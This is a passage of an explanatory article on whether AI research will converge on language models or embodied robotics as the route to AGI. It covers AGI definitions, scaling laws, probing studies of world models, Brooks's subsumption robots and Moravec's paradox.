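# Will AI laboratories settle on one path to AGI? Language models, robots and the record so far

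## What it would mean for AI research to follow one path

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies have said they intend to build one. During the 2010s the large laboratories divided their research among groups with little in common technically. Some trained programs to play games, some taught robot arms to grasp objects, and others worked on recognising images or translating text. Each group had its own data and tests of progress. Since OpenAI released the text model GPT-3 in 2020, the laboratories have moved much of their money and staff to large language models, which learn mainly from writing.

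Some researchers expect this movement to continue until a language-based system reaches AGI. Others hold that a general intelligence has to learn through a body, by perceiving and acting in a world of objects, and that the laboratories will have to return to pursuing different approaches. The two groups often misunderstand each other, partly because they use the same words, especially "AGI", to mean different things.

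### Does AGI include physical work?

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Gubrud's definition, reprinted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), covers systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Such operations take place in physical settings like factories and battlefields, but Gubrud requires only intelligence and does not mention a body.

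The charter that OpenAI published in 2018 has the same gap. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without specifying whether plumbing and nursing count. The omission matters more now. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. His claim is easier to take seriously if the definition covers only work done at a computer than if it covers all paid work, including physical jobs such as plumbing.

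Most recent definitions of AGI explicitly do not require physical abilities. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Google DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" treats physical abilities as adding to a system's generality but not as a precondition for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term in its overview *AGI* to mean AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even on projects that last for months. The overview describes general-purpose robots as something AGI might later lead to. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks and sets aside forecasts about robotics.

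In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went furthest in turning such a definition into a measurement. They took the cognitive range of a well-educated adult as their standard, split it into ten abilities worth ten points each, and adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. They left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs, though moving a virtual mouse quickly and accurately does count, under "speed". Gary Marcus, a co-author, objects to looser standards in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He complains that economic definitions have displaced cognitive ones, and that success on benchmarks does not by itself show general intelligence.

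A few definitions of AGI do require physical competence. The criteria for Metaculus' forecasting question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) included assembling a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related fields, defines a more demanding version of AGI, "Physical AGI", as a system that solves unfamiliar real-world problems across many domains and acts reliably in the physical world, about as well as capable people do.

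Burnell and colleagues fall somewhere in between. Their framework lists ten mental faculties, and one of them, generating outputs, includes controlling a body or a robot's motors as well as writing and speaking. They say there are many ways to combine the tests within a faculty into one score, but they have not settled on one. A system that writes very well but cannot move an arm might therefore pass or fail, depending on the method used.

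A definition of AGI can therefore settle whether a system must be able to do physical work to qualify, but not whether it must *learn* through a body in order to think well. The dispute between the routes is about this second question. Someone might accept a purely cognitive definition and still believe that no machine will meet it without years of handling objects. It is also possible to insist on physical work and expect a model that learned from text to pick it up at the end.

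### How these systems learn

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The first stage of building one is pretraining, usually on next-token prediction. Engineers split a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in the tokens up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares this prediction with the token that does come next, so nobody has to label the text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the text reads "the cup fell on the floor" and the network gave "floor" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the step over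 trillions of tokens.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system tries something, a reward signal scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. For a model that writes software, the score can depend on whether the program passes its tests. For a chatbot, it can come from people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

In robotics, the policy is the part of the system that turns observations into actions. Several times a second or more, it takes in camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, often with an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs the next movement. Engineers can train a policy by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate recordings of people steering the robot. Vast amounts of text were already on the web, but people have to record most of the robot movements needed for training.

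The name "language model" has become a little misleading. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for both visual and auditory processing, but gave GPT-5 four out of ten for visual processing and six out of ten for auditory. Laboratories also train their models with reinforcement learning after pretraining, let them use tools, and give them extra computation for hard problems. Genewein and colleagues describe this combination as today's paradigm, and say it is unclear whether it is enough for AGI or can be extended to get there.

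The language route now means trying to build general intelligence on a model pretrained mainly on text, with images, code, tools and reinforcement learning added. Hardly anyone at a large laboratory still defends using text alone. The embodied route means trying to build general intelligence mainly from perception and action in a physical or simulated body. A model that learns from web text and then from robot recordings belongs partly to both, which is one reason to look at where a system's abilities come from before deciding which route its success supports.

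### Bodies, simulated bodies and software

"Embodied" also has more than one meaning. A physical robot has a place in the world, wears out, and learns no faster than real time allows. A simulated body has limbs and mass inside a physics program. It can fall over thousands of times an hour without breaking parts, but the program only approximates real friction and contact. A software environment, such as a set of files, a web browser or a code interpreter, contains no body.

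A system in a software environment can still act and find out what its actions did. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, imagine a language model on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It looks for websites where it can sell code fixes or data processing, writes its own tools, and compares how much each method earns. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets the model past bot checks, but contributes no ideas. The model has no body, but its actions have consequences, such as an invoice going unpaid. Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent like this could have what they think intelligence requires, including grounding, which is a connection between a system's symbols and the things or consequences they stand for.

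Their example makes it harder to claim that language models only read and that only robots learn from experience. But it is a thought experiment, and they assume that the agent works as intended. A real agent also depends on its harness, the software that gives a general model its observations, tools and action commands. Burnell and colleagues point out that when testers evaluate the whole system together, the intelligence they attribute to the model varies with the harness. The same problem arises when the harness connects the model to a robot.

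### Turing's two suggestions

The choice between routes is as old as the field. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which proposed the imitation game as a test of machine thought, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers working for fifty years might write an adult mind by hand. He thought a quicker method desirable and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. The child would have no legs and possibly no eyes, but this did not much worry Turing, who cited Helen Keller as proof that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

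Turing had also tried teaching by reward and punishment, but saw that a pupil taught only this way can receive no more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. A child learning a poem like this would have to guess the words and take a blow for every wrong guess. Turing therefore wanted a separate channel for giving orders in a symbolic language. Present practice is fairly similar, in that pretraining on text supplies most of what a model knows before reinforcement learning begins.

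Turing ended the paper by asking which intellectual fields machines should start with. Many people, he wrote, favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. One could also argue for giving the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teaching it to understand and speak English as a child is taught, by pointing things out and naming them. Turing said he did not know which was right, but wrote, "I think both approaches should be tried."

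Turing's advice to try both approaches has held up better than his particular pairing, which doesn't match today's language and embodied routes well. His abstract route started with chess, and he placed learning English in the route that gave the machine sense organs. Neither route included a model that learns English from text, without anyone pointing things out to it. The closest precedent in the paper is the pupil without legs or eyes. The sense-organ proposal also didn't require the machine to move about or handle things, which many defenders of embodiment now think essential.

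### Four levels of consolidation

A research path is a programme with its own main source of data, training objective and measure of progress. Consolidation is the movement of separate groups onto one such path, and groups can draw together at any of four levels:

- Goal: the groups want the same result, such as AGI, and may disagree about everything else.
- Architecture: they use the same kind of network. The commonest is now the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.
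- Trained model: they start from the same weights, so that whatever one group's data has put into the network is there for the others to use.
- Team: they work in one organisation, under one management and with one budget for computers.

OpenAI's GPT-3 and Whisper, the speech transcriber it released in 2022, are both transformers, but they are separate models. GPT-3 learned its weights by predicting text, and Whisper learned its own by matching hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech to transcripts. An engineer moving between the projects would have found much that was familiar, but training one model did not improve the other.

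A common architecture is therefore weak evidence that research has settled on one path. It helps people and tools move between groups, but the groups' data, objectives and measures of progress remain as separate as before. A common trained model is much stronger evidence, because its value to a new group depends on transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another. A robotics group has good reason to start with a language model if learning from text makes its robot better at clearing a table, but otherwise the group gets a large, slow network with no benefit.

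The number of teams working on robots can shrink even as models become able to do more. GPT-6 Astra has controlled robots in tests without a robot-specific policy, and in November 2026 OpenAI closed its robotics team for the second time.

### Which route can work, which comes first, and who works on it

The question of whether AI will follow one path can mean whether a given route can reach AGI, whether it will get there first, or whether laboratories will assign all their researchers to it. People often confuse these questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

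Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence without a body is possible, but concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because a sufficiently rich and consistent digital environment is so hard to build. METR allows for the opposite order, in which AGI automates the research that leads to general-purpose robots. If Brockman is right about GPT-6 Astra, Ma and Narayanan's prediction proved wrong within the year. But that would show only that a language-based system came first under a definition that leaves out physical work. An embodied system might still reach AGI later, or go further.

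Laboratories may also assign staff for commercial reasons. A company might keep a robotics group because it wants to sell robots, whatever it believes about intelligence, or close one to free computers for a product that earns more. Genewein and colleagues add that a new paradigm may show its worth only at large scale, and that reaching that scale takes a great deal of investment and engineering, possibly with tools that suit the old paradigm better. If every large laboratory has committed its computers to one recipe, a better one could go unrecognised because nobody has tried it at the necessary scale. The laboratories' agreement would then be weak evidence about which recipe was best.

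## GPT-3 and the argument that language modelling leads to AGI

In the 2010s, a laboratory that wanted one program to translate French and another to answer trivia questions usually needed a separate dataset for each. By the end of the decade, researchers could start both programs from the same pretrained network, but they still had to train it further on thousands of labelled examples of each task (fine-tuning). GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, suggested that they could often skip this step. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the model and reports tests of it without fine-tuning.

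OpenAI put each task in GPT-3's input instead of fine-tuning the model on it. A typical input contained 10 to 100 solved examples followed by a new case, and GPT-3 continued the text. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights didn't change, so it kept nothing from the examples once the input ended. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 71% right, while a fine-tuned model that also couldn't look anything up got 60.5%. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86%, against a previous record of 68%. But it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

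In-context learning also meant that groups that had previously shared an architecture could now share a trained model. A group with a new language task could begin by writing a prompt, and an improvement to the model might help every group that used it. Brown and colleagues were unsure whether the model was learning a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognising one from its training. They thought the ability to translate must come from training, and that GPT-3 was more likely to be learning afresh when it had to use a made-up word.

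### The scaling law

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a much larger model would be better. A few months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained transformers ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion and found that one short formula fitted their results:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

L is the loss, the average pretraining penalty per token on text the model did not train on. N is the number of weights, excluding the tables that convert tokens and their positions into numbers. The exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as models grow, and Kaplan and colleagues measured it at about 0.076. N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, that sets the height of the curve. Its value depends on how engineers split the text into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning. The formula applies when a model has plenty of data and trains long enough to use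 it.

Suppose N increases tenfold. N_c cancels out, and the new loss divided by the old one is

L(10N) / L(N) = 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84

A tenfold increase in the number of weights lowers the loss by about 16%, whatever the starting size. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 for a model with 100 million weights and 2.38 for one with a billion. The probability the model typically gives the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from about 6% to about 9%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many weights.

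These gains are modest, but a laboratory could forecast them by training a series of small models and drawing a line through their losses. It could then estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. Brown and colleagues extended the trend over another hundredfold increase in computation and found only slight deviations.

The formula can't hold forever, because it predicts that the loss approaches zero as models grow. Most sentences could continue in several ways, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten for this reason, and guessed that it might do so at a loss of around 1.7, with a model of about a trillion weights, though they warned that these numbers were very uncertain. Later researchers added this minimum loss to the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses a version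 with three parts: an irreducible loss, a term that shrinks as the model grows, and one that shrinks as the data grows. This version is also fitted to experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating such laws as local descriptions, since different experimental conditions can give different slopes.

The practical advice that came with the first law lasted only two years. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a laboratory with ten times more computation should make its model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) tested this with more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The paper also introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, trained with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an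 earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla did better than both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best ratio was about 20 tokens per weight, and GPT-3 had trained on only one or two. So GPT-3, which had persuaded many people of the value of scale, was trained on far too little data for its size.

### The argument, premise by premise

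The scaling law concerns text prediction, and getting from there to AGI takes several more claims. People who favour the language route rarely list them together, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Text records much of what people know.
2. To predict text well, a model has to represent the things that the text describes.
3. Prediction improves by a foreseeable amount as models, data and computation grow.
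4. The world has enough text and code for this to continue.
5. People do most cognitive work, including AI research, on computers or could do so. A system that learned from language could therefore take over much of that work, and help to solve robotics afterwards.

Kaplan and colleagues start from something like the first claim, writing that language can efficiently express "the vast majority of reasoning tasks". GPT-3's trivia score supports that claim for factual knowledge. The fridge question suggests a gap, since people seldom write down what everybody knows from handling food. Brown and colleagues conceded that their model lacked a great deal of context because it had no experience of video or physical interaction. Critics who think intelligence needs a body regard this as the central flaw. Laboratories have filled part of the gap by adding images, but neither text nor photographs record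 very well how hard to grip an egg.

### Does good prediction require a model of the world?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of GPT-3's authors, gave the best-known defence of the second premise on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2023. He argued that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. People's thoughts, feelings and circumstances shape what they write, so a good enough predictor would have to infer them. Sutskever thought such a system might even surpass the people whose writing it learned from, because it could predict what an imaginary person wiser than anyone alive would say.

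The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, later set out the case for and against scaling in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer says that training looks for the most efficient compression of its data, and that the best way to compress a physics textbook is to understand physics. The Skeptic replies that the training algorithm did the compressing. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and giving him the finished theory would not have made him more intelligent. A model could therefore contain a good account of the world and still be bad at forming new ones.

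Researchers can test whether models contain such an account, most easily in a world small enough to know completely. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the board game Othello. They trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. They gave the network, Othello-GPT, neither the rules nor a board, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

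Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network that takes Othello-GPT's internal activity as input and predicts whether each square is black, white or empty. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so they also altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Similar findings exist for ordinary language models. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites work showing that Meta's Llama-2 encodes places and dates in a form that a simple probe can recover.

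The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, in which Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan. One model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. The researchers then forced detours by overriding some of the model's turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds, and with a 10% chance, hardly any were valid. They also tried to draw the map implied by the routes of a model trained on random routes, and got streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

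A model can do this well on ordinary routes without a good map because many intersections allow the same turns. If it confuses two of them, its next prediction may still be legal, and the mistake shows up only later. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in astronomy. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. When they searched for the formula that best described its force predictions, they never got Newton's law. They got a different and meaningless formula for each group of galaxies they tried.

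*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) partly overturned the taxi result. The researchers looked inside the model trained on random wandering and found a very accurate map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also found a signal for the direction of the destination. The model got lost because it stored thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long, unfamiliar journeys the signal for the right intersection became too weak to stand out from the others. When they strengthened this signal after every move, the share of successful journeys in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

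More than a quarter of journeys still failed, so the map was of limited use to the model on unfamiliar routes. The models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes didn't have much of a map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% to 17% of intersections in them to the same standard.

The model trained on random routes learned the layout of the city, while those trained only on efficient journeys learned much less. The taxi study by Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games recovered the structure of the game well and one trained on championship games did badly. The random datasets were also the largest, so quantity may explain part of the gap. But the difference matters for the language argument because human writing is purposeful in the way that a championship game is. People generally publish the finished proof and leave out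 the wrong turns. The web may make up for this by covering the same things from many angles, but experiments on Othello and taxis can't show whether it does.

Tests on models trained on real text are more encouraging. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short stories in which characters move objects from place to place, and asked where an object ended up. When people had to recall the answer, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the most complicated they read. Models reached human level at only 410 million weights, and two models with about 70 billion weights were nearly perfect throughout. Replacing the objects' names with nonsense words made little difference, so the models were not just guessing from where such objects usually belong. The comparison somewhat favours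 the models because they had the whole story in their input, while people had at most 40 seconds to read it.

Mazes have given more mixed results. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that the success of several commercial models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the maze down. Someone with a clear picture of a maze should cope with more than one notation. But these were small, cheap models even when the study appeared, and larger ones may be less sensitive to notation.

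Sutskever's claim is too strong if it means that good prediction always requires an understanding of what lies behind the data, because the orbit model is a counterexample. The claim is easier to defend if it means that good prediction tends to require this understanding when the data are varied enough, and the argument for the language route needs only this weaker version.

### Predictable returns and the supply of text

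The third premise is well supported for the loss. Patel notes that OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It is harder to predict what a lower loss will allow a model to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth curve could hide sudden changes in ability, and said researchers would need to check whether improvements in loss carried over to useful tasks. Patel's Skeptic objects that models already beat people at predicting the next token, a skill nobody particularly wants for its own sake.

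A shortage of data looked like the more immediate problem. By Chinchilla's ratio, a model with a trillion weights needs about 20 trillion tokens, nearly a thousand times as many as the largest dataset Kaplan and colleagues used. In December 2023, Patel's Skeptic expected high-quality text to run out within a year. The Skeptic also estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist.

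The Believer answered that models would help make their own data. If a model solves a hard programming problem once in a hundred attempts, a laboratory can reward the successful attempt and train on it. The success rate might then rise to ten in a hundred, and later to ninety. The Skeptic objected that reinforcement learning had so far only brought out abilities that models had already learned in pretraining. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel that data would probably not be a blocker, but declined to give details.

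The Believer was closer to the truth, at least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. Laboratories have since used reinforcement learning on such problems to get large improvements. But the argument now depends on a different fourth premise. The original premise was that the world already held enough text and code. The new one is that models can generate what is missing, which works best where something can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. Checking a business strategy or a historical interpretation is much harder.

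Sutskever came to think that scaling would not be enough. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said pretraining as we know it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. Back on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do, and thought they still generalised far worse than people.

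Sutskever had an interest in saying so. In 2024 he had left OpenAI to co-found Safe Superintelligence, a small company whose prospects depend on ideas mattering more than spending. His statement was also less of a reversal than it seemed. The GPT-3 paper, which he co-wrote in 2020, had said that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits" and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images. Laboratories later added all three. Sutskever did not say that language had been the wrong place to start, which is closer to the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist.

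### How far the route had come by late 2026

When Patel wrote his debate, GPT-4 could solve 1.7% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test in which a model makes changes to real software projects. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, could solve 4.8%. The Skeptic took these scores as a sign that language models could not handle long, complicated work.

That judgement now looks wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that month, in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", that both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning step by step. It is now hard to argue that systems built on text prediction can only repeat what they have read.

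The results in software are large but less clear-cut. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article "AI boosts worker productivity". Writing code was evidently only one of the things holding projects back, since people also have to decide what to build, review the code and get it to work with everything else.

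The rest of the fifth premise depends on AI research, which is supposed to lead from computer work to robotics. Language models already help with this research routinely. Beckmann and colleagues, for instance, used them to help design experiments and write code for the taxi study. Doing the research unaided seems much harder for them. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. This was a single task, and the models that proved VP ≠ VNP were newer, so the result isn't conclusive. But proving theorems and choosing worthwhile experiments may be fairly separate skills.

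None of these results tests the last step, from research on computers to robots that work. A proof checker can check a proof in minutes, and a laboratory can run thousands of copies of it. Testing whether a new method helps a robot fold shirts eventually requires watching a robot fold them in real time. Simulation helps to the extent that it models cloth accurately. A very capable AI researcher might learn more from each trial or build better simulators, and then the language route would reach robotics much as its supporters expect. The AI researcher might also spend years waiting for hardware. GPT-6 Astra's control of robots without a robot-specific policy is more direct evidence on this point than any theorem.

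We also can't learn much from the proofs about how much pretraining on text contributed, because it was only one part of building the systems that produced them. They do show that an approach that begins with language can produce such proofs.

### Anthropic's concentration on language and code

Anthropic organised itself around this argument from the beginning. Dario Amodei, who had guided the scaling-law project at OpenAI, left and co-founded the company in 2021. His co-founders included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who were listed first and second on the scaling-law paper, and Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper.

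OpenAI and DeepMind had both spent years on games and robots before language models became the main focus, whereas Anthropic started with language models. Its early research was about turning them into helpful and harmless assistants, and in 2022 its researchers reported that this training was compatible with teaching a model to write Python. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, handled only text when it was released in 2023 and could also take images as input from 2024. In 2025 the company released Claude Code, a programming agent.

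Code suits the language route unusually well. It is text, the web has a lot of it, and a computer can run it to see whether it works, so it provides both pretraining data and rewards for reinforcement learning. Companies will pay for it. AI researchers also spend much of their day writing code, so a laboratory with a good coding model can use it to build the next one. A company that believed the fifth premise would want to automate this kind of work first.

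By late 2026 Anthropic's models were among the strongest available, so a laboratory evidently did not need a background in games or robotics to reach the front of the field. But Anthropic's history is weaker evidence that researchers are converging than it looks. Its founders were already convinced by the scaling results, and the company then hired for the work they had chosen, rather than trying several routes and settling on one.

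## Brooks's robots and the argument that intelligence needs a body

The case against relying on language is older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s most AI researchers wrote facts and rules in a formal language and had programs reason with them, an approach now called symbolic AI. Robots worked the same way. Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in California in the late 1960s, used a camera to update a symbolic description of its surroundings, then made a plan from that description and followed it. It could find its way between rooms and push blocks about. But the rooms contained little except large painted blocks and wedges, and the engineers had chosen the lighting and the dark skirting boards so that the program could find the edges of objects.

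Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought such descriptions were a mistake. An ordinary office is too cluttered, and changes too often, for a program to keep a full model of it. From the mid-1980s his group built robots with no central model, and he concluded from them that AI had to begin with bodies.

### Robots without a central model

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how several of these robots worked. The earliest, Allen, had sonar sensors and three layers of control. The bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, four times weaker at twice the distance. It added up the pushes and moved the robot in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it. The middle layer picked a random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to the pushes, so that Allen wandered without hitting anything.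 The top layer used the sonar to find distant places and steered towards them, checking how far the robot had really moved.

Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture. Each layer connects sensors to motors and can work without the layers above it. A higher layer takes control by sending messages that block or replace the signals on a lower layer's wires. Each message lasts two ticks of the robot's clock, less than a tenth of a second on most of the robots, so the higher layer has to keep sending them. When it stops, the simpler behaviour resumes.

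Herbert, a more ambitious robot, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. The parts of its program did not send messages to one another. One part drove the robot until a can was in front of the arm. Another part monitored the wheels and extended the arm when they stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, the fingers closed and the arm pulled back as they would have after a search, because the program did not depend on how the can had got there.

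Brooks summed up the principle as "the world is its own best model". A program does not need to store the fact that the robot has arrived if it can check the wheels. The robots still made some use of internal models. One of them, Toto, built a map by giving each landmark its own small group of processes and linking the groups for neighbouring landmarks. Brooks's 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation" became known for rejecting all internal models, partly because of its title. Jordanous (2020), in an article also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's reply that he had rejected the traditional schemes and explicit goals, and that a robot could have partial models of the world.

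### What Brooks concluded

Brooks drew from these robots what he called the physical grounding hypothesis, which is that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. He meant that the system has to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. Typed input and output do not count, so a chatbot would fail both requirements.

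His other argument came from evolution. By Brooks's dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and humans in roughly their present form only 2.5 million years ago, so humans have existed for less than a tenth of one per cent of the history of life. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that language and reason must be fairly simple once an animal can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive, because those abilities had taken nearly all of the history of life to evolve.

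Brooks saw that the same dates could support the opposite view. Progress was fast once symbols arrived, so perhaps symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could start there. He answered that robots controlled by symbols had performed worse than his own. That was a reasonable answer in 1990, but it compares two ways of controlling a robot and leaves open what a system needs if it never has to move through the physical world. Evolution also had to produce animals before there could be any writing, whereas a language model starts with text that people have already written.

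The robots didn't get much further. Herbert was unreliable, and there is no record of it fetching a can from start to finish without a fault. Brooks acknowledged several open problems, including how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate and how to avoid designing each one by hand. He also noted that the work had nothing to do with neural networks. People who favour the embodied route today often cite Brooks, but their robots usually learn from data, while his mostly followed rules his group wrote. The approach did well commercially in simpler machines. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded in 1990, used similar ideas in the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

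Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, accepted much of Brooks's criticism of symbolic AI but not his remedy. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), he argued that researchers could study complete agents in real environments by using an operating system or a database as the environment. Experiments would be cheaper, and researchers would not have to solve problems of vision and movement that had little to do with intelligence. Laboratories now train programming agents in much the way he proposed.

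### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the shock of the early 1970s, when researchers first attached cameras and arms to their reasoning programs. The programs reasoned roughly as well as first-year students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow tasks such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

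His explanation, like Brooks's, was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain are very well organised for it. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it. We think of chess as hard and walking as easy because everyone can walk.

This explanation has exceptions in its simple form. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks a skill has to be both old and under strong selection before evolution makes it hard to match. He also argues that genes can't contain the brain's equivalent of trained weights, because the human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes, by his estimate, and the connections in a brain would need about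 100 terabytes. Genes can still contain a design for the brain and a way for it to learn. If Erdil is right, robots may need a better learning method, which a laboratory might find without building many robots.

Erdil predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and much of software engineering before car repair, plumbing or surgery. Two years later that looks like a good forecast. But Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it seems true mainly because of the tasks researchers talk about. Noughts and crosses is easy for people and computers alike, and predicting share prices is hard for both, so neither gets much attention. If you leave out all such tasks, the rest will show the pattern Moravec described, whether or not his evolutionary explanation is right. Computer vision was a standard example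 of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012.

Arvind Narayanan also wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research was still very much unsolved. That was out of date for mathematics by the end of the year. But he had suggested that AI's progress in a field may depend on whether a machine can check the answers. The mathematical results fit that suggestion at least as well as they fit Moravec's account.

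Even if the paradox holds, it does not show that intelligence needs a body. It might suggest the opposite, because if reasoning is easy for machines, a machine could perhaps reason without ever learning to walk. Moravec needed the further claim, made in *Mind Children*, that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it. The proof of VP ≠ VNP and the other mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that claim, because the systems behind them had never moved anything. Its defenders can say that the models picked up the older knowledge second-hand from people's writing, but that would mean a machine can get it by reading.

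### Three claims about bodies

People who say that intelligence needs a body may mean several different things, and they often use evidence for a modest claim to support a much stronger one. The strongest is that a body is necessary:

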